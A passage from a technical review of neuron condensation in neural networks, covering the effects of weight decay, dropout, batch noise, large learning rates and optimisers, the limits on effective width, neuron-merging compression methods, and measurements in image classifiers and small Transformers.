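When the training loss reached its minimum at epoch 447, the network fitted the four points closely, but its neurons still pointed in widely scattered directions and its curve differed from the target between the points. The neurons' amplitudes then shrank until about epoch 16,000, when they had nearly stopped changing. By then the directions had begun to converge but were still dispersed. By epoch 80,000, the neurons that were active on the data had formed tight groups, and the curve was close to the target everywhere. The error on 10,000 evenly spaced test inputs therefore fell long after the network had fitted its training data, a delay known as grokking.

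When training starts from small weights, the neurons first gather at one or two directions, and the number of groups then grows. In the weight-decay run, many directions instead contracted to a few. The two kinds of network can look alike at the end of training, but they look very different when the training loss first becomes small. At epoch 447, the neurons in the weight-decay run did not yet appear condensed.

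### How weight decay makes neurons turn

Weight decay shortens weight vectors without turning them, so its effect on direction is indirect. For a neuron with output weight a whose input weights w (bias included) point at angle θ, gradient flow gives

dθ/dt = 2(a/|w|)Q′(θ),

where Q(θ) is the average of rᵢReLU(xᵢcos θ + sin θ) over the examples and Q′ is its slope. As before, rᵢ is yᵢ − f(xᵢ). (Xu and colleagues define the errors with the opposite sign, so a peak of Q is a minimum in their paper.) Q plays the same role as the function G in early alignment, with the remaining errors in place of the labels, so neurons with positive output weights turn towards its peaks and the others towards its troughs.

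Without weight decay, the errors vanish once the network fits its data. Q is then zero everywhere, and each neuron stops wherever it happens to be. Weight decay keeps pulling the outputs towards zero, and only a non-zero error can counteract this pull. If r and y are the vectors of errors and labels, the errors follow

dr/dt = −2(K + λI)r + 2λy.

For a fixed tangent kernel K, the errors settle at r = λ(K + λI)⁻¹y, where I is the identity matrix and y contains the labels. The tangent kernel is a matrix that describes how strongly a training step on one example changes the output on each of the others. In the simple case where K multiplies the labels by a number κ, each error is λ/(κ + λ) times the label, or about 0.1% of the label for κ = 1 and λ = 0.001. The network fits the data almost perfectly, but the small remaining errors keep changing the direction of the neurons' input weights.

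In the second stage, the errors grow because the entries of K depend on the sizes of the weights, and K shrinks as the weights do. If κ falls from 1 to 0.1, the errors rise from 0.1% to 1% of the labels. As long as weight decay dominates the change in the weights, K shrinks like e^(−2λt) and Q grows like e^(2λt), where t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. In this run, Q would double about every 3,500 epochs.

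The amplitudes determine where this growth ends. Weight decay makes a² − |w|² shrink exponentially, so a neuron's output weight and input weights gradually become equal in size. For a neuron with a positive output weight and |a| = |w|, the amplitude A then follows

dA/dt = 2A(2Q(θ) − λ).

A neuron's amplitude grows if Q(θ) is above λ/2 and shrinks if it is below. As neurons grow, they reduce the errors, which lowers the peak of Q they are on. The peaks therefore settle at a height of about λ/2, and the amplitudes level off.

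In the third stage, the neurons gather at these peaks. Around a peak at θ* with height R, Q equals R cos(θ − θ*) as long as a neuron stays active on the same examples. A neuron near the peak approaches it at a rate of 2R times its distance from the peak. The peak may move, but this affects all nearby neurons equally, so they still approach one another. With R = λ/2, the angle between two such neurons shrinks like e^(−λt) and halves about every 6,900 epochs. A group 30° wide at epoch 16,000 would be about 0.05° wide at epoch 80,000. Xu and colleagues observed a nearly exponential contraction of the two main groups.

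This rough calculation also explains why condensation took so much longer than fitting. The speed of fitting depends on K, while the speed of condensation depends on the far smaller λ. Halving the weight decay should roughly double the time until the groups are tight.

### Which steps have proofs

Xu and colleagues proved a theorem about each stage, but the theorems do not combine into a proof that weight decay leads to condensation:

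- **Fitting.** As the width goes to infinity, the errors reach their resting values while K changes by a vanishing fraction. The theorem requires distinct inputs and an initialisation exponent g of at least 1/4 and below 1/2. It is the only one of these results that starts from random initial weights.
- **Possible directions.** For n examples and fixed errors, Q has at most 4n peaks and troughs, provided that it is not zero throughout any range of directions in which neurons are active. With four examples, the 200 neurons have at most 16 directions to gather at.
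- **Shrinking.** Q grows like e^(2λt) for a limited period. The theorem assumes that no neuron becomes active or inactive on any example, that each neuron's output and input weights stay comparable in size, and that Q and its slope are small relative to λ at every neuron's direction.
- **Contraction.** The width of a group shrinks exponentially. This theorem assumes that |a| = |w| exactly, that the peak keeps a minimum height and moves slowly, and that the neurons start near it, in a range where they are all active on the same examples.

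Another theorem limits how fast a peak can move if the amplitudes barely change, and the evidence that they barely change comes from the experiment. No theorem shows that a network leaving the second stage satisfies the conditions for the third. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this gap and describe their contribution more as the link between weight decay and direction than as the theorems.

Two control runs on the same four points support the explanation:

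| Initial standard deviation | Weight decay | Fitting | Neurons at epoch 80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | none | a few hundred epochs | no condensation |
| 0.12 | 0.001 | a few hundred epochs | two dominant groups and a third with low amplitude; every active neuron belongs to a group |
| 0.005 | none | slower | two dominant groups; some active neurons with low amplitude remain scattered |

The first two runs differ only in weight decay, so weight decay caused the condensation in the second. The third run reached a similar result from small weights without weight decay. On three further targets, each with three kinks, the networks again fit quickly and condensed late. In these runs the neurons condensed onto more directions than were needed to fit the targets, and weight decay left the final curves slightly off the targets. All these networks had a single input. Xu and colleagues also report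 aligned weights in a small transformer, a case their analysis does not cover.

### Solutions with few neurons

A simpler argument for why weight decay might favour condensed networks starts from the fact that, for any neuron, a² + |w|² is at least 2|a||w|, with equality when |a| = |w|. A ReLU neuron can always be rescaled so that |a| = |w| without changing the function. The minimum penalty on squared weights under such rescaling is therefore λ times the sum of the amplitudes |a||w|.

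This sum can differ between networks that compute the same function. For example, two opposite ReLU neurons on the x₁ axis can represent the function x₁, and so can one opposite pair at 60° and another at −60°. The first network needs two neurons with amplitude 1, for a total of 2, and the second needs four, for a total of 4. Both have zero loss without weight decay, but with weight decay the first network, whose neurons are aligned, has the lower objective.

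A geometric argument limits how many neurons an optimal network needs. On n training points, each neuron's output is a vector with n components, and the network's predictions are a weighted sum of these vectors. By Carathéodory's theorem, a subset of at most n + 1 neurons, with readjusted amplitudes, can produce the same predictions with the same total amplitude. For four training points, a network with five neurons can therefore reach the lowest possible objective, however wide the original was. The weight-decay paper by Xu and colleagues cites Savarese and colleagues (2019) and Parhi and Nowak (2021) for similar results on related problems. It also cites Pilanci and Ergen (2020), who rewrote the training of two-layer ReLU networks as a convex problem with a penalty that favours sparse solutions.

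None of this shows that gradient descent finds such a solution. In a convex problem every local minimum is a global one, but gradient descent updates the original weights, and the objective is not convex in those weights. For example, if all weights start at zero, training leaves them there, even though the network then predicts zero for every input. The argument also shows only that at least one optimal network has few neurons, and others may have many. Nor does it establish how long training would take to reach a solution with few neurons. In the weight-decay experiment, the neurons were still scattered long after the network had fitted its data.

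### Dropout

Dropout is another common technique that changes what training favours. At each training step, it sets each neuron's output to zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise divides it by p, which keeps the average output unchanged. *Implicit Regularization of Dropout* (Zhang and Xu, 2022) showed that, on average, this adds a term to the loss.

Let cⱼ(xᵢ) = aⱼσ(wⱼ·xᵢ) be the contribution of neuron j to the output on example i. Dropout multiplies it by 1 + ηⱼ, where the random number ηⱼ is (1 − p)/p if the neuron stays on and −1 if it does not. The mean of ηⱼ is zero and its variance is (1 − p)/p. The error on example i becomes

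f(xᵢ) − yᵢ + η₁c₁(xᵢ) + … + ηₘcₘ(xᵢ).

When we square this and average over the random numbers, all the cross terms disappear, because the ηⱼ are independent and have mean zero. For half the mean squared error, the average loss is the ordinary loss plus

R₁ = (1 − p)/(2pn) × the sum of cⱼ(xᵢ)² over all neurons and examples.

This term favours similar neurons. Suppose there are two neurons and two training points, both with label 1. If the first neuron outputs (1, 0) on the two points and the second outputs (0, 1), the network fits both labels and the sum of squares is 2. If both neurons output (0.5, 0.5), the fit is just as good but the sum is only 1. More generally, if the two neurons' outputs must add up to a vector o, we can write them as o/2 + u and o/2 − u. Their squared lengths add up to |o|²/2 + 2|u|², which is smallest when u = 0 and both neurons give the same outputs. Xu and colleagues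 make this argument intuitively in their overview, saying that if any neuron may disappear at any step, the others must be able to replace it.

R₁ is smaller when the same total output is split among more neurons. A single neuron that outputs (1, 1) has a sum of squares of 2, while 1,000 neurons that each output a thousandth of this have a sum of 0.002. Dropout therefore favours many neurons that share a few directions. Weight decay does not favour a larger number of neurons, because splitting a ReLU neuron into copies leaves the total amplitude unchanged.

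The two-neuron argument assumes that one neuron could fit all the data. For more general data, Zhang and Xu proved a result about two-layer ReLU networks with one input and an added linear term that dropout does not affect. Suppose such a network fits its data exactly, and two neurons facing the same way have kinks at different places between the same two neighbouring training points. An arbitrarily small change to the weights can then lower R₁ while keeping the fit exact, except in the intervals at the ends of the data. The same is true if the curve switches between bending upwards and downwards more often than the data require. A network at a minimum of R₁ among exact fits therefore has at most two kink positions in each interval away from the ends, one for each direction a neuron can face. The number of examples thus limits the number of groups, but like the argument about sparse solutions,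 this result does not show that training reaches such a minimum.

### Dropout experiments

Zhang and Xu tested the effect of dropout on two-layer networks of 1,000 tanh neurons, which their theorem does not cover. The target was tanh(x − 6) + tanh(x + 6), and the initial weights had a standard deviation of about 0.5, well inside the linear regime. Without dropout, the weights stayed close to their initial values during training, and the fitted curve oscillated between the data points. With dropout at p = 0.9, which turned each neuron off a tenth of the time, the neurons with non-negligible amplitudes had input weights pointing in only a few directions, and the curve was smoother. The results were similar in the first layer of a network with two hidden layers and in ReLU networks.

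In a further experiment, a network was trained without dropout for 200,000 steps, until its loss was small. Training then continued either with dropout or with R₁ added to the loss and no dropout. In both cases, the network left its first solution and reached a condensed one. This is strong evidence for the explanation because the second version has no randomness, so adding R₁ is enough to make the neurons condense, even in a network that already fits its data.

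Zhang and Xu report an exception: a network trained with dropout on a single data point does not condense. This is because R₁ depends only on the neurons' outputs on the training data. With one example, each neuron's output is a single number, so neurons can have equal outputs even when their input weights point in different directions.

In the overview by Xu and colleagues, a tanh network trained with dropout from ordinary initial weights reached a low loss much sooner than one trained by gradient descent from small initial weights. This makes sense because the dropout network did not have to grow its weights from near zero before it could begin to fit the data. The comparison does not isolate the effect of dropout, since the two runs also differed in their initial weights. It also concerns only the loss, so it does not establish which network's neurons condensed first.

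### Noise from small batches

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is random too, because each step uses only a small batch of examples. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) argues that this randomness can make neurons more alike. Identical neurons stay identical under SGD, whichever examples are in the batch. When two neurons are nearly identical, the random part of the difference between their updates is roughly proportional to the difference between their weights.

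Noise of this kind tends to shrink the difference. Suppose each step multiplies the difference by either 1.6 or 0.5, with equal probability. One step of each kind multiplies it by 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8, so after ten of each it is about 11% of its original size. The average over many runs still grows by a factor of 1.05 per step, but only because the difference becomes very large in a few rare runs.

Chen, Kunin and colleagues derived an exact condition for training to keep a single weight near zero, assuming the weight stays at zero once it reaches zero. Let L″ be the curvature of the loss at zero and D″ the curvature of the noise strength there. A weight that starts close enough to zero is likely to stay close if L″ + D″/2 is positive, but not if it is negative. Noise can therefore hold the weight near a point where the loss curves downwards, such as a saddle or even a local maximum. The noise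 strength is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, so higher learning rates and smaller batches should both strengthen the pull towards zero.

Chen, Kunin and colleagues also give a sufficient condition for many weights, and they apply the theory to a single neuron trained with random label noise. Both of the neuron's weights collapse to zero if the noise is strong enough compared with the correlation between input and label. The evidence that neurons become identical is a two-neuron example and experiments on image classifiers. The proofs treat SGD as a continuous random process, and the researchers leave the extension to discrete steps for future work.

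The experiments used two standard image classifiers, VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, with the smooth activation function GELU in place of ReLU. After 100,000 training steps for VGG-16 and a million for ResNet-18, several layers contained large clusters of neurons with nearly identical weights. Sorting the neurons by their input weights alone revealed the same clusters in their output weights. Such close matches in both sets of weights are a stronger result than condensation, which requires only that the input weights share a direction.

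Larger learning rates and longer initial phases at a high learning rate usually left a smaller fraction of independent neurons. The count of independent neurons excludes both duplicates and neurons with very small weights, so a lower count does not necessarily mean that more neurons have merged. Reducing the batch size changed the number of independent neurons with no simple trend. This is a bigger problem for the theory, because if noise were the whole explanation, reducing the batch size should have had the same effect as raising the learning rate.

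Zhang and Xu found no clear condensation in their 1,000-neuron tanh network when they trained it without dropout on batches of two examples. This is compatible with the results of the image experiments, some of which used a learning rate of 0.1. Zhang and Xu's was at most 0.001, and the theory predicts a weak pull for small steps. Batch noise also disappears once a network fits every example exactly, because each example's gradient is then zero. Dropout noise persists then, and the dropout term R₁ does not depend on the learning rate. Zhang and Xu present the run as a test of SGD, but they list Adam as the optimiser, so it did not test plain SGD.

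### Large steps without noise

Large learning rates can promote condensation even when every step uses all the data. *Loss Spike in Training Neural Networks* (Li, Xu and Zhang, 2025) studies spikes, in which the loss suddenly rises and then falls back. A spike begins when the steps are too large for the curvature of the loss. For a single weight θ with loss hθ²/2, a step with learning rate η multiplies θ by 1 − ηh. If η = 0.05 and h = 44, this factor is −1.2, so each step takes the weight past zero and leaves it 20% further from zero than before. Training is stable only if the curvature h stays below 2/η, which is 40 here. In a neural network, the overshooting can move the weights into a flatter region, where training becomes stable again.

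Li and colleagues trained a ReLU network of 500 neurons and a smaller tanh network, each twice from the same initial weights, once with a small learning rate and once with a large one. With the small learning rate, the loss did not spike and the weights stayed closer to their initial values. With the large one, the loss spiked and the neurons with significant amplitudes tended to gather in a few directions. Training used all the data at every step, so noise from sampling the data cannot have caused the difference.

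It is less clear whether the spikes themselves caused the condensation, because the two runs in each pair differed at every step, not just during the spikes. Li and colleagues measured condensation as the variance of the neurons' angles around their average direction, with longer weight vectors counting for more. This variance fell along with the largest curvature of the loss, both when they raised the learning rate and when they reduced the initial weights. But the two quantities also fell together early in a run that had no spikes. Li and colleagues describe the relationship as a correlation and leave the cause open.

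Their measure, the variance of neuron directions, can also mislead when there are several groups. Two equally heavy groups at exactly 30° and 150° have an average direction of 90° and a variance of 60² = 3,600 square degrees. Neurons spread evenly from 30° to 150° have a variance of only 1,200, although they have not condensed at all. The plots of individual neurons are therefore better evidence than the variance. In the tanh runs, neurons may also have condensed more easily than intended. Li and colleagues wanted initial weights in the linear regime, but their listed standard deviation of 1/√m corresponds to g = 1/2, which is on the critical line.

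A possible explanation is that large steps limit the size of the weights. When a two-layer ReLU network fits its data exactly, the sum of the curvatures in all directions is, up to a constant, the average over examples of

σ(wⱼ·xᵢ)² + aⱼ²σ′(wⱼ·xᵢ)²|xᵢ|²,

added up over all neurons. Larger weights on active neurons make this sum larger. With n examples and one output, the loss at an exact fit curves in at most n independent directions, so a limit on the largest curvature also limits the sum. Steps that are too large for solutions with big weights could therefore act somewhat like weight decay. Zhang and Xu proved that the dropout term R₁ also reduces this sum when training starts from an exact fit. Neither fact shows that lower curvature makes neurons share directions, and no one has tested this link directly.

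### Adam and Muon

Most of the theory concerns gradient descent, but practitioners usually train large networks with other optimisers. Adam is the standard choice for language models, and Muon is a newer alternative. According to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), they differ in how they rescale the gradient. Adam adjusts the step size for each weight separately, while Muon adjusts it for each singular direction of a layer's gradient matrix. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) explains that Muon discards the singular values of its gradient estimate and keeps only the singular directions.

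Muon and Adam may affect condensation differently. If a layer's gradient has two singular values, 10 and 0.1, gradient descent moves the weights 100 times as far along the first direction as along the second, while Muon moves them equally far along both. Early alignment depends on one direction outgrowing the rest, so Muon might weaken it. Adam's first step moves every weight by nearly the same amount, whatever the size of its gradient. In the earlier example where small tanh neurons have D = (0.8, 0.4), Adam would initially push those with positive output weights along (1, 1), so they would still share a direction, but at 45° instead of 26.6°.

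Neurons also condense under Adam, which Zhou and colleagues used in their tests of the multiplicity rule and Zhang and Xu used in their dropout runs. Neither study shows whether Adam strengthens or weakens the effect compared with gradient descent. There appear to be no published measurements of condensation under Muon. A fair comparison of the three methods would need to cover weight decay as well as small initial weights. Once the network has fit the data, weight decay leaves only small errors, and gradient descent turns the neurons slowly because its steps are proportional to these errors. Adam and Muon both rescale small gradients into larger steps, so they could change how long this late condensation takes, or whether the neurons settle at all.

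## How far the effective width falls

Small initial weights, weight decay and dropout can all cause neurons to form groups with similar input weights. The layer's effective width then depends on how many groups form and how similar the weights are within each group.

### How many directions the data allow

The limits described so far on the number of groups depend on the data, not the width, but they rise with the number of examples. For example, the limit of 4n directions in the weight-decay analysis by Xu and colleagues would allow four million groups in a layer trained on a million one-dimensional examples.

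In *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2025) explain why more data can instead lead to fewer groups. The vector D(w), which determines where a small neuron turns, is an average over the examples. With n examples of d components each, it differs from its expected value by an amount of order √(d log n/n), whatever the neuron's direction. As n grows, the extremal vectors therefore cluster around the few directions they would have with unlimited data. For symmetric input distributions, there is one such direction if a single ReLU neuron generates the labels, and two if the labels are a linear function of the input. Boursier and Flammarion conjecture that the number of directions stays small whenever a small network generates the labels.

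They also proved that when the target is linear with noise and n exceeds a certain multiple of d³ log d, the fully trained network computes the same function on the data as two ReLU neurons with nearly opposite directions, however wide the layer is. The theorem requires small initial weights and excludes inputs nearly perpendicular to the target's direction.

They trained 10,000 neurons on Gaussian inputs with five components, which violate this last condition. With 500 examples, 31% of the neurons ended up with an absolute cosine similarity above 0.9 to the direction of the least-squares fit. With 5,000 examples, 91% did. Only about 1.5% of random directions in five dimensions would come that close. The remaining 900 neurons in the 5,000-example run may point in many directions, so the effective width was probably not exactly two. But they had little influence on the function, since the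 training loss was only slightly below that of the least-squares fit.

### Orthogonal data

The number of directions can be very large if all the inputs are perpendicular. This is possible only when each input has at least as many components as there are examples. In the earlier example with two data points, neurons active on one point turned until they were active on both, because the points were less than 90° apart. With perpendicular points, moving towards one point does not change a neuron's response to another, so a neuron that starts inactive on a point stays inactive on it.

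Suppose all the labels are positive. Each neuron with a positive output weight then turns towards the label-weighted sum of the points on which it was active at the start. Every non-empty subset of the n points gives a different direction, so there are 2ⁿ − 1 directions. (If the labels have both signs, each subset must contain labels of only one sign.) With twenty points, there are about a million directions. Among 1,000 such neurons, the expected number of pairs that share a direction is about 0.5, so early alignment produces hardly any groups.

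*Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks* (Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, 2022) proves that, as the initial weights shrink to zero, the trained network becomes equivalent to two neurons, one fitting all the positive labels and the other all the negative ones. The proof requires the layer to start with at least one neuron that has a positive output weight and is active on every point with a positive label, and a counterpart for the negative labels.

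Such a neuron dominates because it grows fastest. If the labels are all 1, a neuron active on k points grows at a rate proportional to √k. Once the fastest neuron has fitted every positive label, no errors remain to make the others grow. But with 20 positive labels, only about one random neuron in two million has a positive output weight and is active on all 20 points. The width needed to include such a neuron therefore grows exponentially with the number of examples. A wider layer is more likely to contain one, so it can end up with a smaller effective width.

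The result also depends on extremely small initial weights. A neuron active on 19 of the 20 points grows at 97.5% of the leader's rate. If both start at a size of 10⁻⁶ and grow exponentially, the slower neuron is at about 0.7 when the leader reaches 1. Both would have to start at about 10⁻⁷⁹ for the slower neuron to be below 0.01 at that point.

In *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026) analysed much narrower layers, which almost certainly lack these special neurons. The layers' widths range from a multiple of log n to far below 2^(n/2). They proved that, as the initial weights shrink to zero, training jumps from one saddle to the next, and exactly one neuron grows at each jump. This neuron fits every remaining example that activates it and whose label matches the sign of the neuron's output weight.

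For example, suppose a layer has three neurons with positive output weights, and the data are four perpendicular points of length 1 with label 1. Neuron A is active on points 1, 2 and 3, neuron B on points 3 and 4, and neuron C only on point 1. A grows fastest and fits its three points. Point 3 then no longer has an error, so B, which is still tiny, turns towards point 4 and fits it. C never grows, because A has already fitted its only point. The layer's effective width falls to two because C stays near zero, not because neurons condense, since A and B point in perpendicular directions.

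In a larger random layer, each new neuron fits about half of the remaining labels of its sign, so about log₂ n neurons fit nearly all the data. Town and colleagues trained six neurons on 64 points with positive labels, starting from weights of size e⁻⁵⁰⁰ (about 10⁻²¹⁷). The loss dropped suddenly at the times their algorithm had predicted from the data and the initial weights alone. They also proved that if all labels are 1 or −1, the trained network's total amplitude is at most five times the smallest total that can fit the data.

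Boursier and Flammarion conjectured that, when trained on n orthogonal examples, a layer with at least n but far fewer than 2ⁿ neurons keeps a relatively large effective width that increases with n. The halving argument suggests the increase is slow, since doubling the number of examples adds only about one neuron for each sign of label. Town and colleagues did not prove how the effective width or the total amplitude depends on the width of the layer.

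### The cost of merging nearly aligned neurons

These proofs describe limits in which neurons align perfectly or stay at zero. In a real layer, neurons in the same group point in slightly different directions, so merging them changes the function.

Two ReLU neurons with input weights (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.436) have a cosine similarity of 0.9, or an angle of about 26°. If both have an output weight of 1, merging them into the first gives a neuron with input weights (1, 0) and output weight 2. At x = (1, 0), the pair outputs 1.9 and the merged neuron outputs 2, an error of about 5%. At x = (0, 1), the pair outputs 0.436 but the merged neuron outputs 0. The error therefore depends on where the data lie. It also shrinks as the neurons align, and with a cosine of 0.999 the error at (0, 1) would be only 0.045.

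The output weights matter too. If they were 10 and −10, the merged neuron would have output weight 0 and contribute nothing, while the original pair outputs −4.36 at (0, 1). Two neurons that nearly cancel can still compute something useful through the small difference between their directions, and a heatmap of cosine similarities would not show this.

Farrugia-Roberts's effective width with tolerance ε measures how close a layer is to being losslessly compressible, meaning that a narrower layer could compute exactly the same function. The result depends on how the neurons are grouped. Suppose three neurons have equal biases and input weights of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and ε is 0.1. A procedure that starts with the neuron at 0.6 puts all three into one group. If it starts at 0.5, it adds the neuron at 0.6 but needs a second group for the one at 0.7. A layer with thousands of neurons has far too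 many possible groupings to check them all. Some groupings also allow a merged neuron's output weights to cancel, which removes another neuron.

The proof that this problem is NP-complete concerns the worst case. It uses artificial networks whose best grouping encodes a logic puzzle, and Farrugia-Roberts notes that the problem may be much easier for trained networks. Simple algorithms often work well for k-means clustering, for example, although that problem is also hard in the worst case. Even if an algorithm doesn't find the best grouping, finding one with few groups proves that a smaller network is nearby. Finding one with many groups doesn't rule this out, because a better grouping might exist.

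A network can also be compressible without having weights near those of a losslessly compressible network, because very different weights can produce similar functions. Farrugia-Roberts leaves open how much of the compressibility of trained networks comes from being near a losslessly compressible one, but cites some evidence from Casper and colleagues (2021). They found many neurons with weak or correlated outputs in trained networks and could remove or merge them with little effect on performance.

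### Merging neurons in trained networks

Chen and Xu (2024), in *Efficient and Flexible Method for Reducing Moderate-size Deep Neural Networks with Condensation*, tested the idea directly. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a threshold and compute the cosine similarity of every pair of neurons in a layer.
2. Find the neuron with the most neighbours above the threshold, make these neurons a group, and repeat with the rest.
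3. Keep the input weights of the group's main neuron. Multiply each member's output weights by the length of its input weights divided by the length of the main neuron's, and add them up.
4. Retrain the smaller network. If the loss has risen too much, go back and use a higher threshold.

The first test used a network that speeds up simulations of burning methane. The network had four hidden layers, started with small weights, and was trained without weight decay. The test included three rounds of merging neurons, each followed by another 5,000 training steps.

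| Stage | Cosine threshold | Width of first two hidden layers | Weights | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 3,200 and 1,600 | 6.80 million | 0.0228 |
| First round | 0.9 | 2,205 and 1,600 | 5.19 million | 0.0169 |
| Second round | 0.8 | 1,105 and 1,600 | 3.40 million | 0.0145 |
| Third round | 0.999 | 1,105 and 1,309 | 2.85 million | 0.0143 |

The final network had 42% of the original weights and gave almost the same temperatures in a simulation of a turbulent flame. Each round included more training, so the fall in the loss does not show that merging improved the network. Chen and Xu place the network after the first round between the original at 5,000 steps and at 10,000 steps, so merging seems to have undone some progress. They also trained a network of the final size from scratch, and it failed to converge in the flame simulation. The merged network had trained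 for 20,000 steps in total, so this comparison is fair only if the small network trained for as long.

The reduction was also modest. At a threshold of 0.9, more than two thirds of the first layer's neurons remained, so the layer had some redundancy but was far from equivalent to a handful of neurons.

After the first layer had shrunk, the input weights of the second-layer neurons had much higher cosine similarities, even before any retraining. Merging at a threshold slightly below 0.999 might have left fewer than ten of these neurons. Chen and Xu leave the reason for future research, but a likely explanation is that cosine similarity in a deeper layer depends on the scale of the neurons before it. Suppose two second-layer neurons have input weights (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0. Dividing the input weights of the first ReLU neuron in the previous layer by ten and multiplying its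 output weights by ten leaves the function unchanged, but the second-layer weights become (10, 1) and (10, −1), with a cosine of 0.98. Merging sums the output weights of each group, so it can also make a few components dominate every input weight vector in the next layer. The second-layer neurons may therefore have become more similar by this measure without computing more similar functions.

### Convolutional layers

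In an ordinary convolutional layer, the method puts each filter's weights for all input channels into one vector, then groups and merges these vectors as before. Merging is again exact for ReLU filters that share a direction.

For their test on CIFAR-10 images, Chen and Xu used MobileNetV2, a compact classifier for mobile devices. Most of its spatial filters each process a single channel, so two filters with identical weights still receive different inputs. Merging them also requires combining the filters that produce those inputs. Those filters generally can't be combined exactly, so they used a least-squares approximation.

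They merged neurons one layer at a time and retrained the network briefly after each merger. In the first round, with a threshold of 0.88, the number of parameters fell from 2.24 million to 1.14 million. Accuracy was mostly above 70% immediately after a merger and could exceed 80% after one training step. With further training, the network reached 88.01%, compared with 88.16% for the original. The smallest network had 258,212 parameters, 11.5% of the original, and its accuracy was 83.21%, so it made about 42% more mistakes than the original.

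The accuracies before retraining are the most informative, because retraining can repair the damage from a poor merger. They show that merging preserved much of the network's function, but that the groups were not equivalent to single filters. The last reduction is especially weak evidence of condensation, because its threshold of 0.4 allowed filters up to 66° apart to be merged. It removed more than 60% of the remaining parameters, yet accuracy was still 75.45% before retraining and recovered fully afterwards.

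### Compression without condensation

Successfully reducing a wide network to a smaller one does not prove that its neurons had condensed, because wide networks can be compressible for other reasons. In *Theoretical Compression Bounds for Wide Multilayer Perceptrons*, El Cheairi, Gamarnik and Mazumder (2025) proved that wide networks contain smaller ones with competitive performance, including some made by removing whole neurons. Their proof makes no assumptions about the data and shows that compressibility increases with width.

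*Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) chooses which neurons to merge by comparing their outputs on a batch of inputs instead of their weights. To be merged, two neurons must have similar outputs and be active on nearly the same inputs. The second condition helps prevent errors like the one at (0, 1) in the example above, where one neuron was active and the other was not.

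Kuniya and Ohkubo (2026), in *Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks*, merged neurons without retraining, which makes theirs a stricter test of whether the network's function survives. They trained ten networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 sigmoid neurons on MNIST and grouped the neurons by their input and output weights. To build a merged neuron, they averaged the group's outputs on 10,000 training images, giving more influence to neurons with larger output weights. They applied the inverse of the sigmoid function to these averages and used least squares to find the input weights that best matched the results. For example, if two equally weighted neurons output 0.9 and 0.7 on an image, the merged neuron should output 0.8, so its weighted input should be about 1.39.

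Kuniya and Ohkubo found that, at strong compression, merging neurons preserved much more accuracy than deleting those with the smallest weights. Merging worked better when they used weights to choose the groups and outputs to construct each merged neuron. Results on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, followed the same pattern with smaller differences. But their clustering method, k-means, divides a layer into however many groups the user requests, whether or not the neurons form natural groups. Isolating the effect of condensation would require applying the same merging method, without retraining, to a condensed network and to an equally accurate one whose input weights had barely changed during training.

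## Measurements in image networks and language models

Successful merging is only indirect evidence that a large network's neurons have condensed. Researchers have also compared neuron directions directly, first in image classifiers and later in Transformers.

### Image classifiers

The small MNIST network mentioned earlier, from the overview by Xu and colleagues, had a single convolutional layer of 32 tanh filters. Its initial weights had a standard deviation of 96⁻⁴, or about 0.00000001. The researchers trained it with Adam on all the training images at once and stopped when it classified every one correctly, at which point its test accuracy was 97.62%.

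Before training, neither the filters nor their outputs formed groups. By the end, the filters had converged towards two opposite directions, which are almost equivalent in a tanh layer if the weight vectors have similar lengths. We can't judge from the accuracy whether condensation helped, because the overview has no matching run from larger initial weights. The initial weights were also far smaller than normal. Adam's steps can be about as large as the learning rate, here 0.0002, which is 17,000 times the initial standard deviation. After a few steps, the random initial weights probably made up a negligible part of the filters.

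The outputs were more condensed than the weights, probably because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. For example, one filter might have a weight of 1 in its top-left corner and another a weight of 1 in its bottom-right corner, with zeros elsewhere in both. The cosine similarity of their weights is 0, but they give the same output on any patch of uniform brightness.

Xu and colleagues also examined a publicly available ResNet-18 classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The model classifies 73.16% of images correctly. They compared its filters by their weights and by their outputs on 512 images, half of them from the training set. The last of its 17 convolutional layers had condensed by both measures, while the first showed much weaker grouping. Chance cannot explain this difference, because random filters would look less alike in the last layer than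 in the first. A filter in the first layer has 147 weights and one in the last has 4,608, so random filters would have typical cosines of about 0.08 and 0.015, respectively.

This is stronger evidence about ordinary networks than the MNIST experiment, because the model was trained for accuracy and not to study condensation. However, the overview does not report the number of groups in either layer, and it is not possible to tell from a finished network why its filters aligned. Weight decay, batch noise and large learning rates are all possible causes. Zhou and colleagues proved that convolutional filters align early in training, but only for two-layer networks that start from small weights, so their proof does not establish the cause here.

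### Learning to combine functions

Much of the evidence on Transformers comes from a small arithmetic task. *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which the symbols a, b, c and d stand for the functions x + 5, x + 1, x − 2 and x − 8. Each input is a sequence of numbers that contains one pair of these symbols. The model has to apply both functions to the number just before the pair and ignore the other numbers. If the sequence contains 23, a, b, the answer is 23 + 5 + 1 = 29.

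The four symbols form 16 ordered pairs. Training covers 14 of them and leaves out (c, d) and (d, c), for which the correct answer is x − 10. The model sees c and d many times, but never together. One test combines familiar pairs with numbers they were not paired with in training, and a harder one uses the two missing pairs. A model that has learned a separate rule for each pair can pass the first test but has no rule for the missing pairs.

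Zhang and colleagues kept weight decay at 0.01 and varied the initialisation exponent g, so that the initial weights of a layer with n inputs had a standard deviation of n^(−g). In their overview, Xu and colleagues describe four patterns that appear in turn as g rises and the initial weights become smaller:

1. The network memorises the training examples and fails both tests.
2. It handles familiar pairs correctly but not the missing ones, and it gives different answers for (c, d) and (d, c).
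3. It still fails on the missing pairs, but now gives the same answer for both orders.
4. It answers correctly for all 16 pairs.

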